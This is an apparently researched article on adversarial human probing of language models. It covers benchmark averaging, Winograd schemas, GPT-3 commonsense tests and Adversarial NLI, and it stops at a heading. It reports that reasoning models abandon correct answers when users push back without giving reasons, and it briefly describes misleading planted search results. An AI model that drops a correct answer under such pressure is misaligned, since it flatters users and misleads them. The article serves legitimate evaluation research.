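# Adversarial human probing as a test of specific reasoning abilities in AI models

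## What adversarial probing is, and how an average score can hide a missing ability

In adversarial human probing, people deliberately search for questions that an AI model gets wrong but that have a defensible correct answer, to learn whether the model can reason in a particular way. Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, use an example from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who asks whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has read about this, but most people can work out that the answer is no, because a crocodile has short legs and the hedges in a steeplechase are high.

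The target ability of a question is the one kind of reasoning the tester wants to examine. For the crocodile question, it is the ability to combine everyday facts into a conclusion that nobody has written down. A program could answer correctly without using that ability, for instance by answering no whenever it finds no text on the subject. This would be a shortcut, a way of reaching correct answers without using the target ability. To check for a shortcut, a tester can ask the same question about a gazelle, for which yes is the better answer. The gazelle question is a control version, a nearly identical question in which one change reverses the correct answer or removes the need for the target ability. It also reveals response bias, a tendency to favour one kind of answer (here, no) whatever the question.

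Other probes test whether a model can track what another person believes, or whether it notices a condition that the question leaves unstated. An example of the second kind is the car wash question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Some testers improvise in an ordinary chat window. Others work with a model in the loop, so they see its answers as they write and can revise a question until the model fails it. Keeping only the questions that some model failed creates a selection effect, which distorts any score that researchers later compute from them.

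People also search for inputs that make a model break its safety rules, a practice known as red-teaming or jailbreaking. The techniques overlap, but the results bear on different matters. A model that hands over forbidden instructions has failed to refuse, and it may have reasoned perfectly well along the way. In adversarial human probing a hit is a wrong answer, and it counts only if the tester can defend the right one. (Interpretability researchers use "probing" for something else again, the reading of information from a network's internal activations.)

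The usual alternative is a fixed benchmark, a set of questions chosen in advance and given unchanged to every model. The main result is aggregate accuracy, the share of all the questions that a model answers correctly, whatever abilities they require. Every model faces the same test and anyone can repeat it, but the overall score can hide a missing ability.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose that each question in a benchmark depends on one main ability. Aggregate accuracy A is then a weighted average:

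A = Σ w_k a_k

Here w_k is the share of questions that need ability k, a_k is the model's accuracy on those questions, and the shares add up to one. If accuracy on ability k drops by some amount, A drops by only w_k times that amount. A model can therefore lack an ability entirely and still have almost the same average score, if few questions need that ability.

A benchmark might have 1,000 four-option questions, 10 of which need an ability R. Suppose two models each answer 97% of the other 990 correctly. One model has R and does equally well on the 10 that need it, while the other lacks R and guesses on them.

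| | Expected correct, 990 other questions | Expected correct, 10 R questions | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with R | 960.3 | 9.7 | 97.0% |
| Model without R | 960.3 | 2.5 | 96.3% |

The gap is about 0.7 percentage points. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, the difference between two independently tested models has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same proportions of questions, the test would need roughly 5,000 of them for the gap to reach two standard errors. Giving both models the same questions can reduce the noise if they tend to get the same ones wrong, but the two totals would still not show where the difference came from.

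A tester can separate the models quickly by asking only R questions. On ten of them, the model with R is expected to score 9.7 and the guessing model 2.5. With a pass mark of eight, the model with R passes 99.7% of the time and the guessing model about once in 2,400 attempts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that a hundred questions on a pronoun test are plenty to distinguish people who score around 95% from programs that score around 50%, although a hundred respondents would be few for an election poll, where results are close. This approach works only if someone first suspects that R is missing and knows which questions need it.

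Real benchmarks show the same masking, though less neatly. *STaD* (2026) splits accuracy by skill within existing question sets. On a set about dates and durations, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.71 on arithmetic with durations but only 0.02 to 0.14 on putting events in chronological order. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of models whose overall accuracies are within five points of each other. The median pair differed by 1.24 points overall but by an average of 5.02 points on individual skills. Some of the 5.02-point difference is probably noise, because each skill is tested with fewer questions than the full benchmark contains.

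Average scores are informative because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single capability number and finds that it predicts scores across many benchmarks well, even though some models have clear specialities. But a number fitted to benchmark scores reflects how much weight the benchmarks give each ability, so an ability that very few of their questions require will barely affect it.

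Test designers have been slow to address this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, meaning the degree to which a score is evidence for what the benchmark is supposed to measure. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the target was defined as a composite of several abilities, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The paper recommends measuring each component separately, which amounts to reporting the a_k as well as A. This is harder than the formula makes it look, because many questions need several abilities together. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) calls these integrated tasks, which include commonsense questions, and distinguishes them from core tasks, which target a single type of reasoning.

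### What a search can find

Splitting a benchmark by skill helps only with skills its designers thought to include. A person searching freely can write questions that did not exist when the model was trained. This matters because published questions leak into training data. Reusing earlier datasets or human exams raises that risk, and 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed do so.

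A searcher can also follow up on a wrong answer. One wrong answer about a crocodile suggests several explanations, and the searcher can try to tell them apart by changing the animal, changing the obstacle or asking for the reason. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, write that research usually starts with simple, intuitive tests that reveal a glaring failure, and that larger systematic evaluations then establish how general the failure is.

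A benchmark can also miss a weakness because of its writer's habits. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators, which uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles large numbers, and you can't tell this from the score alone. A searcher can try other numbers, though searchers have habits too and may all look in the same places.

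In an early demonstration of adversarial probing, Jia and Liang in 2017 altered SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. As Potts recounts it, one passage stated that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Leland Stanford, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The added sentence does not bear on the answer, but it shares much of the question's wording, and the model now answered Leland Stanford. The top-scoring system fell from 81.1 to 39.4 out of 100. The system that had ranked seventh on the original benchmark came first on the altered version, with 46.6, so the original ranking had not shown which systems were least easily misled by similar wording.

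Following up on failures does not always uncover more errors, however. Li (2026), in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, compared two automatic ways of varying a small bank of hand-written reasoning problems. One chose variations at random, while the other adapted, favouring the kinds of variation that had already produced wrong answers. With equal numbers of queries, the adaptive method found no more confirmed errors than the random one. In the last comparison, both methods found 12 of the 13 distinct failing prompts. The search space was tiny, with 18 problems and 27 combinations of format, distractor and reading instruction, so the adaptive method had little to exploit. A human tester has a far larger space to search and, unlike Li's sampler, can form a theory of what is going wrong, though that theory may be mistaken.

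Adversarial probing can reveal abilities as well as gaps. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality judgements, each with more and less demanding methods. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A tester who rewords a failed question and gets a sound answer has found an ability that the first format hid.

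### What a failure and a correct answer show

Linguists have long distinguished competence from performance, and the distinction also applies to models. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under given test conditions. A probe measures only performance, so a model can fail a probe despite having the ability being tested, or pass without having it.

A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the target ability. It may also fail because of an auxiliary demand, which is something else the question requires, such as counting or guessing what the asker means. Another possible cause is poor elicitation, a poor choice of the prompt, format and tools used to bring out an ability the model may have. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), for example, points to stark differences in results between models that must answer directly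 and models that may first write out their working. Finally, the question may be ambiguous, or its official answer may be wrong.

These alternatives can greatly weaken the evidence from a failure, as the example of ability R shows. A model without R fails a four-option R question 75% of the time, and a model with R fails it 3% of the time. A failure is therefore 25 times as likely from the model without R, which makes it strong evidence that R is missing. But if an awkward format causes a model with R to miss half of such questions, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely from the model without R, which makes it weak evidence.

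Correct answers can lose evidential value in the same way. In the clean case, a model that has R is about four times as likely to answer correctly as one that lacks it (97% against 25%). If a shortcut lets a model without R answer correctly 90% of the time, the ratio falls below 1.1, and a run of correct answers to questions that all allow the shortcut would add almost no evidence that the model has R. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says the distinction between competence and performance "cuts both ways": testers who excuse failures because of task demands must also discount successes that shallow heuristics could explain.

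A model that has ability R but gets 3% of questions wrong will fail at least one of a hundred questions about 95% of the time. So a tester who tries a hundred questions and publishes only a failure has shown almost nothing about whether the model has R. The failure is good evidence that the model lacks R only if it recurs on repeated runs and on new questions of the same kind.

Each rival explanation needs its own check, and the natural one for faulty questions is a human baseline, meaning how people do on the same questions under comparable conditions. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested models that answer questions by searching artificial collections of web pages, and placed one misleading article at the top of the search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. People's accuracy on a sample of the same questions fell from 98% to 93%, so the questions could still be answered from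 the available pages, and ambiguity cannot explain GPT-5's drop. The human sample came from only one of the collections, and *The Synthetic Web* treats it as a check that the task is solvable rather than as a broad comparison of people with models.

Mistakes in scoring need a different remedy, which is to read the answers. Li counted an apparent error only after a review confirmed that the rewording preserved the problem and that the scoring program had picked out the model's actual final answer. In one round, the review confirmed 32 errors and rejected one because the program had misread the response. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the problems were short and few changes were permitted, so testers who write freely should expect a higher rate.

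Even a genuine, repeatable failure can come from a gap in the training data rather than a limitation of the model. Potts describes a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2019, in which researchers train a failing model on a few of the difficult examples and then test it again. Some test sets stopped being difficult, which suggests that the original training data had too few similar examples. Others stayed difficult, and those are more likely to reflect a real limitation of the model.

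### Turing's judge and Levesque's schemas

The idea of testing a machine by free questioning is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. The judge may ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions cover sonnets, addition and a chess endgame. Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether someone "really understands something" or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the accompanying dialogue, which amounts to adversarial probing, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. When told that it would not scan, the examiner tries "a winter's day", which would.

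At the end of the game, the judge decides only who is human. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Without the persona, judges picked it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, although it was the same model with the same reasoning abilities. Most judges made small talk, and few tested reasoning. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

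Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge around 2011 as a test that would be harder to pass by charm. It consists of paired sentences that differ in a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". "It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Each sentence acts as a control for the other, because any rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. The rules also barred pairs that could be resolved by word associations alone, in the hope that passing would require commonsense knowledge.

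The test remained difficult for AI systems for some years. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems, and the others did no better than chance. Language models trained on large amounts of text then raised accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November.

Kocijan and colleagues, three of whom had helped to build or promote the challenge, conclude that success on it did not demonstrate commonsense reasoning. They cite work showing that simple word patterns give away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a storm brings a tree down through a roof, and the word "repaired" goes with roofs far more often than with trees. Those sentences make up 13.6% of the set, too few to explain a score of 90% on their own. Other researchers found that performance dropped significantly once they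 tightened the scoring and controlled for leaks from the training data. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour. Coverage was also thin, with only one schema in the collection dealing with reasoning about what other people know or believe.

Despite the high scores, whether the models had common sense remained an open question. Kocijan and colleagues allow that such systems might well solve schemas in areas the collection didn't cover. For a better test, they suggest giving up some ease of marking, either by setting larger tasks with free-form answers or by questioning a system interactively to see how deep its understanding goes. Davis and his co-author Gary Marcus had already tried the interactive approach on GPT-3 in 2020.

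## Questioning GPT-3 about common sense, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it produced likely continuations of the text it was given. Its output was fluent enough that many people saw it as a step towards general intelligence. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Davis, a computer scientist, doubted that it was, and wrote short prompts about everyday life to test its understanding of the world. OpenAI did not give them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts in August 2020.

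Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list all 157 runs, which cover about 80 distinct prompts. Most prompts begin a small story for GPT-3 to continue. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the prompts at both temperature 0, where GPT-3 always chooses the most probable next word, and temperature 0.7, where it chooses partly at random among the likely ones. Marcus and Davis marked 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

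They also call these totals "essentially meaningless". Before the experiment they had tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those it handled sensibly, without recording how many. The 45% failure rate therefore doesn't show how often GPT-3 went wrong on everyday matters. They warn other researchers not to use the set as a benchmark, since it is unsystematic and contains errors and near repetitions. Every prompt on the list had already produced a failure on AI Dungeon, yet 71 of the 157 runs in the experiment came out right, so many of the earlier failures can't have been very stable.

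### Two prompts worked through

The best-known prompt tests biological reasoning, here the ability to work out what a substance does to the person who swallows it. In the prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, but you are thirsty, so you drink it. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." This is the first of six failures that Marcus and Davis published in *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They argued that GPT-3 gave this answer because it had learnt which phrases tend to follow which, and death often follows this kind of build-up.

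The full list contains the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature 0 all three versions ended in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked them as successes. But the grape juice version serves as a control, and it undermines those successes because GPT-3 predicted disaster whatever was in the drink. The answers did not distinguish the poison from the juice at temperature 0.7 either, where the response bias reversed and the drink with bleach in it "tastes OK".

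A defender of GPT-3 can reply that a storyteller who mentions a blocked nose is usually preparing the reader for trouble, so harm is a reasonable continuation even if the writer knows that grape juice is safe. On that view, the prompt adds an auxiliary demand because the model must also guess that the author wants facts rather than a story.

GPT-3's answer to the other prompt is harder to excuse in this way. Seven people, including Amy, David and George, go to a party. Two of the others get bored, two more go out for beer, and GPT-3 has to say who is left, which tests its ability to keep track of individuals. At both settings it named only Amy and David. The prompt is ambiguous because it never says whether the bored pair went home, but George is still at the party either way. An ambiguous question can still expose an error if the answer is wrong on every reasonable interpretation.

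### Interviews and nonsense questions

Other people got better results by holding a conversation. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, posted a series of "interviews" on the forum LessWrong, including one with GPT-3 playing the physicist Stephen Hawking. Turner asked about a bullet fired straight up in a world where gravity later switches off, and GPT-3 answered two minutes. He calculated that two minutes of gravity would reduce a bullet's speed by about 1,176 metres per second, which is roughly a real muzzle velocity. Turner had to prepare the character first with unrelated physics questions. He also ran the interviews through AI Dungeon, which at the time used the older, weaker GPT-2 for the first reply of each session.

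A reader replied by asking the same character some questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2 in early 2020. When the reader asked how many cookies are on three plates if each plate has one, "Hawking" answered eight. GPT-3 then also wrote the questioner's next line, in which the questioner politely disagreed and gave the right number, three. The reader took this as a sign that GPT-3 had more knowledge than its answers showed.

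The cookie exchange is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question already contained the word "three," and GPT-3 could have produced the same correction by repeating it. The reader's next question is a good control. It described three plates with two cookies on each, so repeating either number would give a wrong answer, and GPT-3 correctly answered six. But this was a single question asked straight after a worked example, so it supports the reader's case only a little. People who shared successes were also selecting their examples, as Marcus and Davis were. Another reader reported that GPT-3's first continuation about two invented words seemed perfectly logical, but that several more attempts produced nonsense.

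In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the software engineer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 with plain questions. He began with a default text suggested by OpenAI, five factual questions with their answers, so that GPT-3 would continue in that format. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but wrongly answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker guessed that no web page compares the two, and moved on to questions people would not normally ask. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

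The test was meant to measure whether GPT-3 can recognize that a question makes no sense. But all five opening examples had received a straight answer, so nothing in the text showed that rejecting a question was allowed. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI fixed this with a new opening text. It described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it gave two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 now rejected the question about bonks, though it gave a probability of only about 36% to starting the "yo be real" reply and 17.5% to starting an ordinary answer. When a tester forced it to start the ordinary answer, it wrote that a quoit has two bonks.

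*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a larger test of the idea, with more examples in the opening text. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of its seven mistakes on the sensible questions were about things nobody could be expected to know, such as the password to a Google founder's email account.

Those figures are good evidence that Lacker's format had hidden some of what GPT-3 could do. However, further questions in the same test showed a shortcut. The examples of nonsense included rocks learning to play the piano and the rainbows of Hawaii, and GPT-3 rejected the sensible questions of where people learn to play the piano and why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Its answers evidently depended partly on how closely a question resembled the examples.

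The idea returned in 2022 in the LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT 3 nonsense*, which gave a shorter version of the prompt. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was detecting unusual questions rather than nonsensical ones. To test this, Davis allowed a third reply, "I don't know", and wrote questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 labeled as nonsense a question about whether there are as many muses as planets, and replied "I don't know" when asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. Davis concluded from a very small sample that GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance, but not reliably. Allowing GPT-3 to reject questions therefore revealed a real ability to detect nonsense that Lacker's questions had missed, though it was less consistent than the first score of 14 out of 15 suggested.

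### Can failures ever prove an inability?

Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 at length in 2020, concluded from cases like these that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failure may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor settings, so Branwen cared whether any prompt worked, not whether a particular one did. Branwen compared this to an intelligence test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. Benchmark evidence also supported the principle. On a test of word meanings, GPT-3 scored below chance with the prompts in OpenAI's own paper and above 70% with better ones.

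On Branwen's terms, to say that GPT-3 cannot do something is to say that no prompt will get it to do it. One good success refutes that claim, but nobody can prove it, because there is always another prompt to try. A claim that GPT-3 can do something is impossible to refute, since its defender can blame every failure on the wording of the prompt. Marcus and Davis complained of this in MIT Technology Review, where they described an optimist who takes any hint of success to mean that "there must be a pony in here somewhere".

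In their example, GPT-3 answers the grape juice question correctly if the prompt first explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offers the two verdicts as options. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3 for advice, but a weaker one to the claim that GPT-3 has some of the relevant knowledge. The distinction between competence and performance allows for an ability that is present but hard to bring out.

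The example also shows that the first half of Branwen's principle needs a condition. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time. If testers try five wordings and the guesses are independent, at least one will be right about 97% of the time. A successful wording is therefore weak evidence until it also produces the right verdict on new cases, especially the version with bleach, where the verdict should be the opposite. A prompt can also give away the answer or the method for finding it, in which case the person who wrote it deserves part of the credit.

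The second half is also too strong if it means that failures never count as evidence. Suppose one in ten sensible wordings would bring out an ability. Thirty independent attempts would then all fail only about 4% of the time, so thirty failures are decent evidence against an ability that is this easy to bring out. They are much weaker evidence against an ability that only one wording in a thousand would reveal. A claim that a model lacks an ability becomes testable once the tester states which kinds of prompt, how many attempts, and how much help the claim covers.

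Repeating a question to GPT-3 adds evidence only if the attempts can differ. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that at temperature 0, GPT-3 returns the same wrong answer every time, even when sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one.

### The retests of 2022

By 2022 OpenAI had released improved versions of GPT-3 to the public. That June, in *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander reran the six failures from the Technology Review article. The newer model got four right and one wrong, and Alexander gave it half credit for the other. One of the four was a question about where someone's clothes are after a visit to the dry cleaner's, which the 2020 model had answered with "I have a lot of clothes." In the half-credit prompt, a lawyer with a stained suit considers going to court in an expensive bathing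 suit. The newer model's answer was that this would be inappropriate but that the court might be lenient.

Alexander argued that every failure Marcus lists gets corrected in the next model, within a year or two. He allowed that Marcus might still be right that such models lack something essential, but said that in that case none of the listed failures is a symptom of it.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning 80 prompts, including those that GPT-3 had got right. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, and concluded that the success rate had risen only slightly, from 45% to 50%, but they found the new version much less prone to bizarre answers and strange tangents.

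They objected mainly to Alexander's method of retesting only failures, which can detect improvement but never deterioration. As an example, they gave a prompt that begins "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." GPT-3 correctly completed the count with "seven" in 2020 but wrote "5" in 2022.

Retesting only the prompts a model failed is misleading even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly half the time. It fails about 50 on the first run. If a tester reruns only those 50, the model gets about 25 right, which looks like progress. The tester has to rerun all 100 to see that the model also fails about 25 of the prompts it first answered correctly, which cancels the apparent gain.

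The 2020 records show how large this effect could be for GPT-3. Marcus and Davis marked 41 runs at temperature 0.7 as failures. For 18 of them, the same prompt had succeeded at temperature 0, with the same model in the same month. Two of the six published failures had also succeeded at the other setting. At temperature 0, GPT-3 suggested sawing a door in half to get a dining table through it, but at 0.7 it suggested taking the table apart. At 0.7, its continuation of a prompt about lemonade stirred with a cigarette turned to the founding of a cremation association, but at temperature 0 it gave a sensible ending. Both are among the four failures that Alexander found corrected. The other two, the grape juice and dry cleaner's prompts, are better candidates for real improvement, though when Davis and Marcus reran the grape juice prompt, they marked the answer only as flawed.

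The effect of temperature also weakens Davis and Marcus's own comparison, because their 45% figure for 2020 pools the two temperatures, while all the 2022 runs used 0.7. Separating the 2020 results by temperature changes the comparison.

| Runs | Successes | Failures | Flawed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, temperature 0 | 48 | 29 | 5 | 59% |
| August 2020, temperature 0.7 | 23 | 41 | 11 | 31% |
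| June 2022, temperature 0.7 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 50% |

At the same temperature, 0.7, successes rose from 31% to 50%, but they fell compared with the results at temperature 0. The comparison at 0.7 is inexact because Summers-Stay had also changed two other settings. The frog comparison has the same problem, since "seven" came from a single run at temperature 0 and "5" from a single run at 0.7, so chance may account for the reversal. GPT-3's arithmetic was also unreliable in 2020. Asked how many trophies remain when someone with 15 sells five and adds one, it answered 15, and Marcus and Davis remarked that this made its success with the frogs less impressive.

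Marking was also a matter of judgement. Davis and Marcus marked one 2022 answer about a diner who has soup but no spoon as a failure. The answer advised asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw. They noted that it was fine apart from the fork. A more lenient marker might have called it flawed rather than a failure, as Alexander in effect did with the bathing suit answer. No one gave the prompts to a group of people for comparison.

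In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up. He argued that it mattered whether the same general weaknesses recurred, not whether the model still failed on the same strings. He offered a bet that, given full access to the coming GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* because he expected them to succeed, though he disagreed with Marcus about what those failures would mean.

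### Later models, and what repeated questioning does to them

*GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post, the six above and nine that Marcus had written for GPT-2. By then the prompts were famous, and commenters suspected that they had entered the training data. One argued that this would hardly help, since the posts printed GPT-3's wrong continuations and not better ones, though Alexander's post had printed several right answers. Another commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is a more useful check but covers very few prompts.

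In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, 700 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, one on common sense and the others on academic knowledge and popular misconceptions. The models answered between 82% and 95% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 78% for the older GPT-4o. Because the questions were fixed rather than written to find new weaknesses, the results don't settle Marcus's point, but they suggest that such models no longer often answer ordinary questions of this sort incorrectly.

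The study mainly examined what happened after a model answered. Whenever the answer was correct, the researchers challenged the model eight times, in random order. They asked whether it was sure, told it to think again, called the answer stupid, claimed to be experts, or proposed a specific wrong answer. None of these messages included a reason to change the answer.

GPT-5.1 gave up a correct answer at least once on 33 of 578 questions, or about 6%. Claude 4.5 had the best first-attempt accuracy of the nine models but did so on 347 of 664 questions, or 52%. In about half of those 347 cases, it returned to the right answer and stayed there. A tester who stopped while its answer was wrong would have recorded a reasoning failure on a question the model could answer both before and afterwards. For all nine models, proposing a particular wrong answer was the most effective or second most effective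 way to make them give up the right one. Claims of expertise were the least effective overall.

In an interview, follow-up questions can help explain a wrong answer, but each one also changes the conditions of the test. If a tester asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, the model gets second chances, and the question may signal where the mistakes are. Asking only after right answers will produce failures caused by pressure rather than a gap in reasoning. The cookie conversation shows a small version of this problem, since "Hawking" simply agreed with the correction once it was in the text.

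Testers can reduce the distortion by starting a new conversation for each variation of a question and by challenging right and wrong answers in the same words. Li and colleagues followed a fixed script, so their results do not show what a person who adapts to the replies could do. They also challenged only correct answers, so they did not measure how often the same messages would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether a model that changes its answer is reconsidering the question or deferring to the questioner.

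## Adversarial NLI: crowd workers against a model in three rounds

Marcus and Davis did not count the prompts they discarded, and they marked GPT-3's answers themselves. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had avoided both problems in *Adversarial NLI*, an earlier and much larger project. They paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write statements that a language model would misjudge, counted the attempts, and had other people check the failures.

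The task was natural language inference, or NLI. A system reads a short text, called the context, and a statement about it, called the hypothesis. It must decide whether the context entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the context "Two girls are playing football in a park" entails "There are children outdoors", contradicts "The park is empty" and leaves open "The girls are sisters".

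By 2019 the best models scored above 90% on the two standard NLI benchmarks, SNLI and MNLI. But models could get many of the answers right without reading the text, because the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label. For instance, people tend to use negative words when they write contradictions. When Nie and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a strong model of the time, only the hypotheses, it still got 71% of SNLI and 60% of MNLI right, while guessing would get about a third.

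### The procedure

Each round of the project went through the same steps:

1. A worker receives a text and a target label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis that should have that label.
2. The model judges the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again with the same text, up to five times in round one and ten times in later rounds. If it chooses another label, the worker explains why it probably went wrong.
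4. Two other people label the pair. If they both agree with the writer, it counts as a confirmed failure. If they disagree with each other, a third person breaks the tie.
5. The researchers set some confirmed failures aside as test questions, train a new model on the rest of the data and start the next round.

The displayed probabilities let workers tell whether a change of wording was bringing the model closer to a mistake. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed failure, which gave them a reason to write hypotheses that other people would accept.

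The first model was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For round two, the researchers switched to the stronger RoBERTa and added the round-one data and a fact-checking dataset to its training. For round three, they added the round-two data. In both later rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The copies still shared most of their weaknesses, and they scored about 20% on the test questions from their own rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing.

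### One failure worked through

In round two, a worker received a text about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name. The target label was entailment, and the worker wrote that Toolbox Murders "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The model labeled this a contradiction. Both checkers agreed with the worker, who explained that two films share the title and were 41 and 15 years old in 2019.

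A reader must subtract dates, know the current year and accept that one title can refer to two films to reach that answer. The model may have failed at any of these steps, or it may have treated two different ages as a contradiction without doing any arithmetic. The writer's explanation shows why the label is right but not which step the model got wrong. A control version that asked only whether the remake was 15 years old would remove the ambiguity in the title. The procedure produced no such controls because a worker's job on a text ended when the model first failed. The label is also out of date. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses today's date should answer "contradiction".

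People can also agree on a label when the right answer is debatable. In a story from round three, Greg fills in a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis was that he gave some of it, and the writer and both checkers called this a contradiction, since "some" usually suggests "not all". The model answered entailment, which is correct in formal logic.

### Effort per failure as a measurement

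Checkers rejected many apparent failures, confirming about 62% in round one and only about half in the later rounds. Li's review of automatically varied problems rejected a far smaller share.

| Round | Model | Source texts | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures | Mean tries | Median time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 125 seconds |
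| Two | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 189 seconds |
| Three | RoBERTa, retrained | Mixed | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 157 seconds |
| Three, Wikipedia only | RoBERTa, retrained | Wikipedia | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 190 seconds |

Nie and colleagues treat the error rates, tries and times as measures of how good each model is. The test questions cannot measure this for the model that workers wrote them against, because they include only its failures. BERT's score on the round-one test is zero by design, and would be zero even if workers had needed a thousand tries for each failure. The number of tries shows whether a model fails constantly or rarely.

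The comparison between rounds assumes that the workers stay equally skilled and the texts equally difficult. The limit on tries also doubled after round one, which by itself raises the mean number of tries. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success, the mean is about 3.4 with a limit of five and 4.5 with a limit of ten. The higher limit therefore explains some of the observed rise from 3.4 to 6.4, but probably not all of it.

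The share of confirmed failures depends much less on the limit. Workers wrote about 5.5 hypotheses per confirmed failure in round one, 12.4 in round two and 11.6 in round three. The last two figures are close because round three added new kinds of source text, including news, fiction, how-to articles, and transcripts of court cases and presidential debates. On Wikipedia texts, workers needed about 14.5 hypotheses per confirmed failure, so RoBERTa had become harder to defeat on the kind of text used in earlier rounds. On the other texts they needed about 11.

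All these figures describe what untrained workers could find within a few minutes. Expert writers, or workers with more time, might have found failures at a different rate.

### From failures to kinds of reasoning

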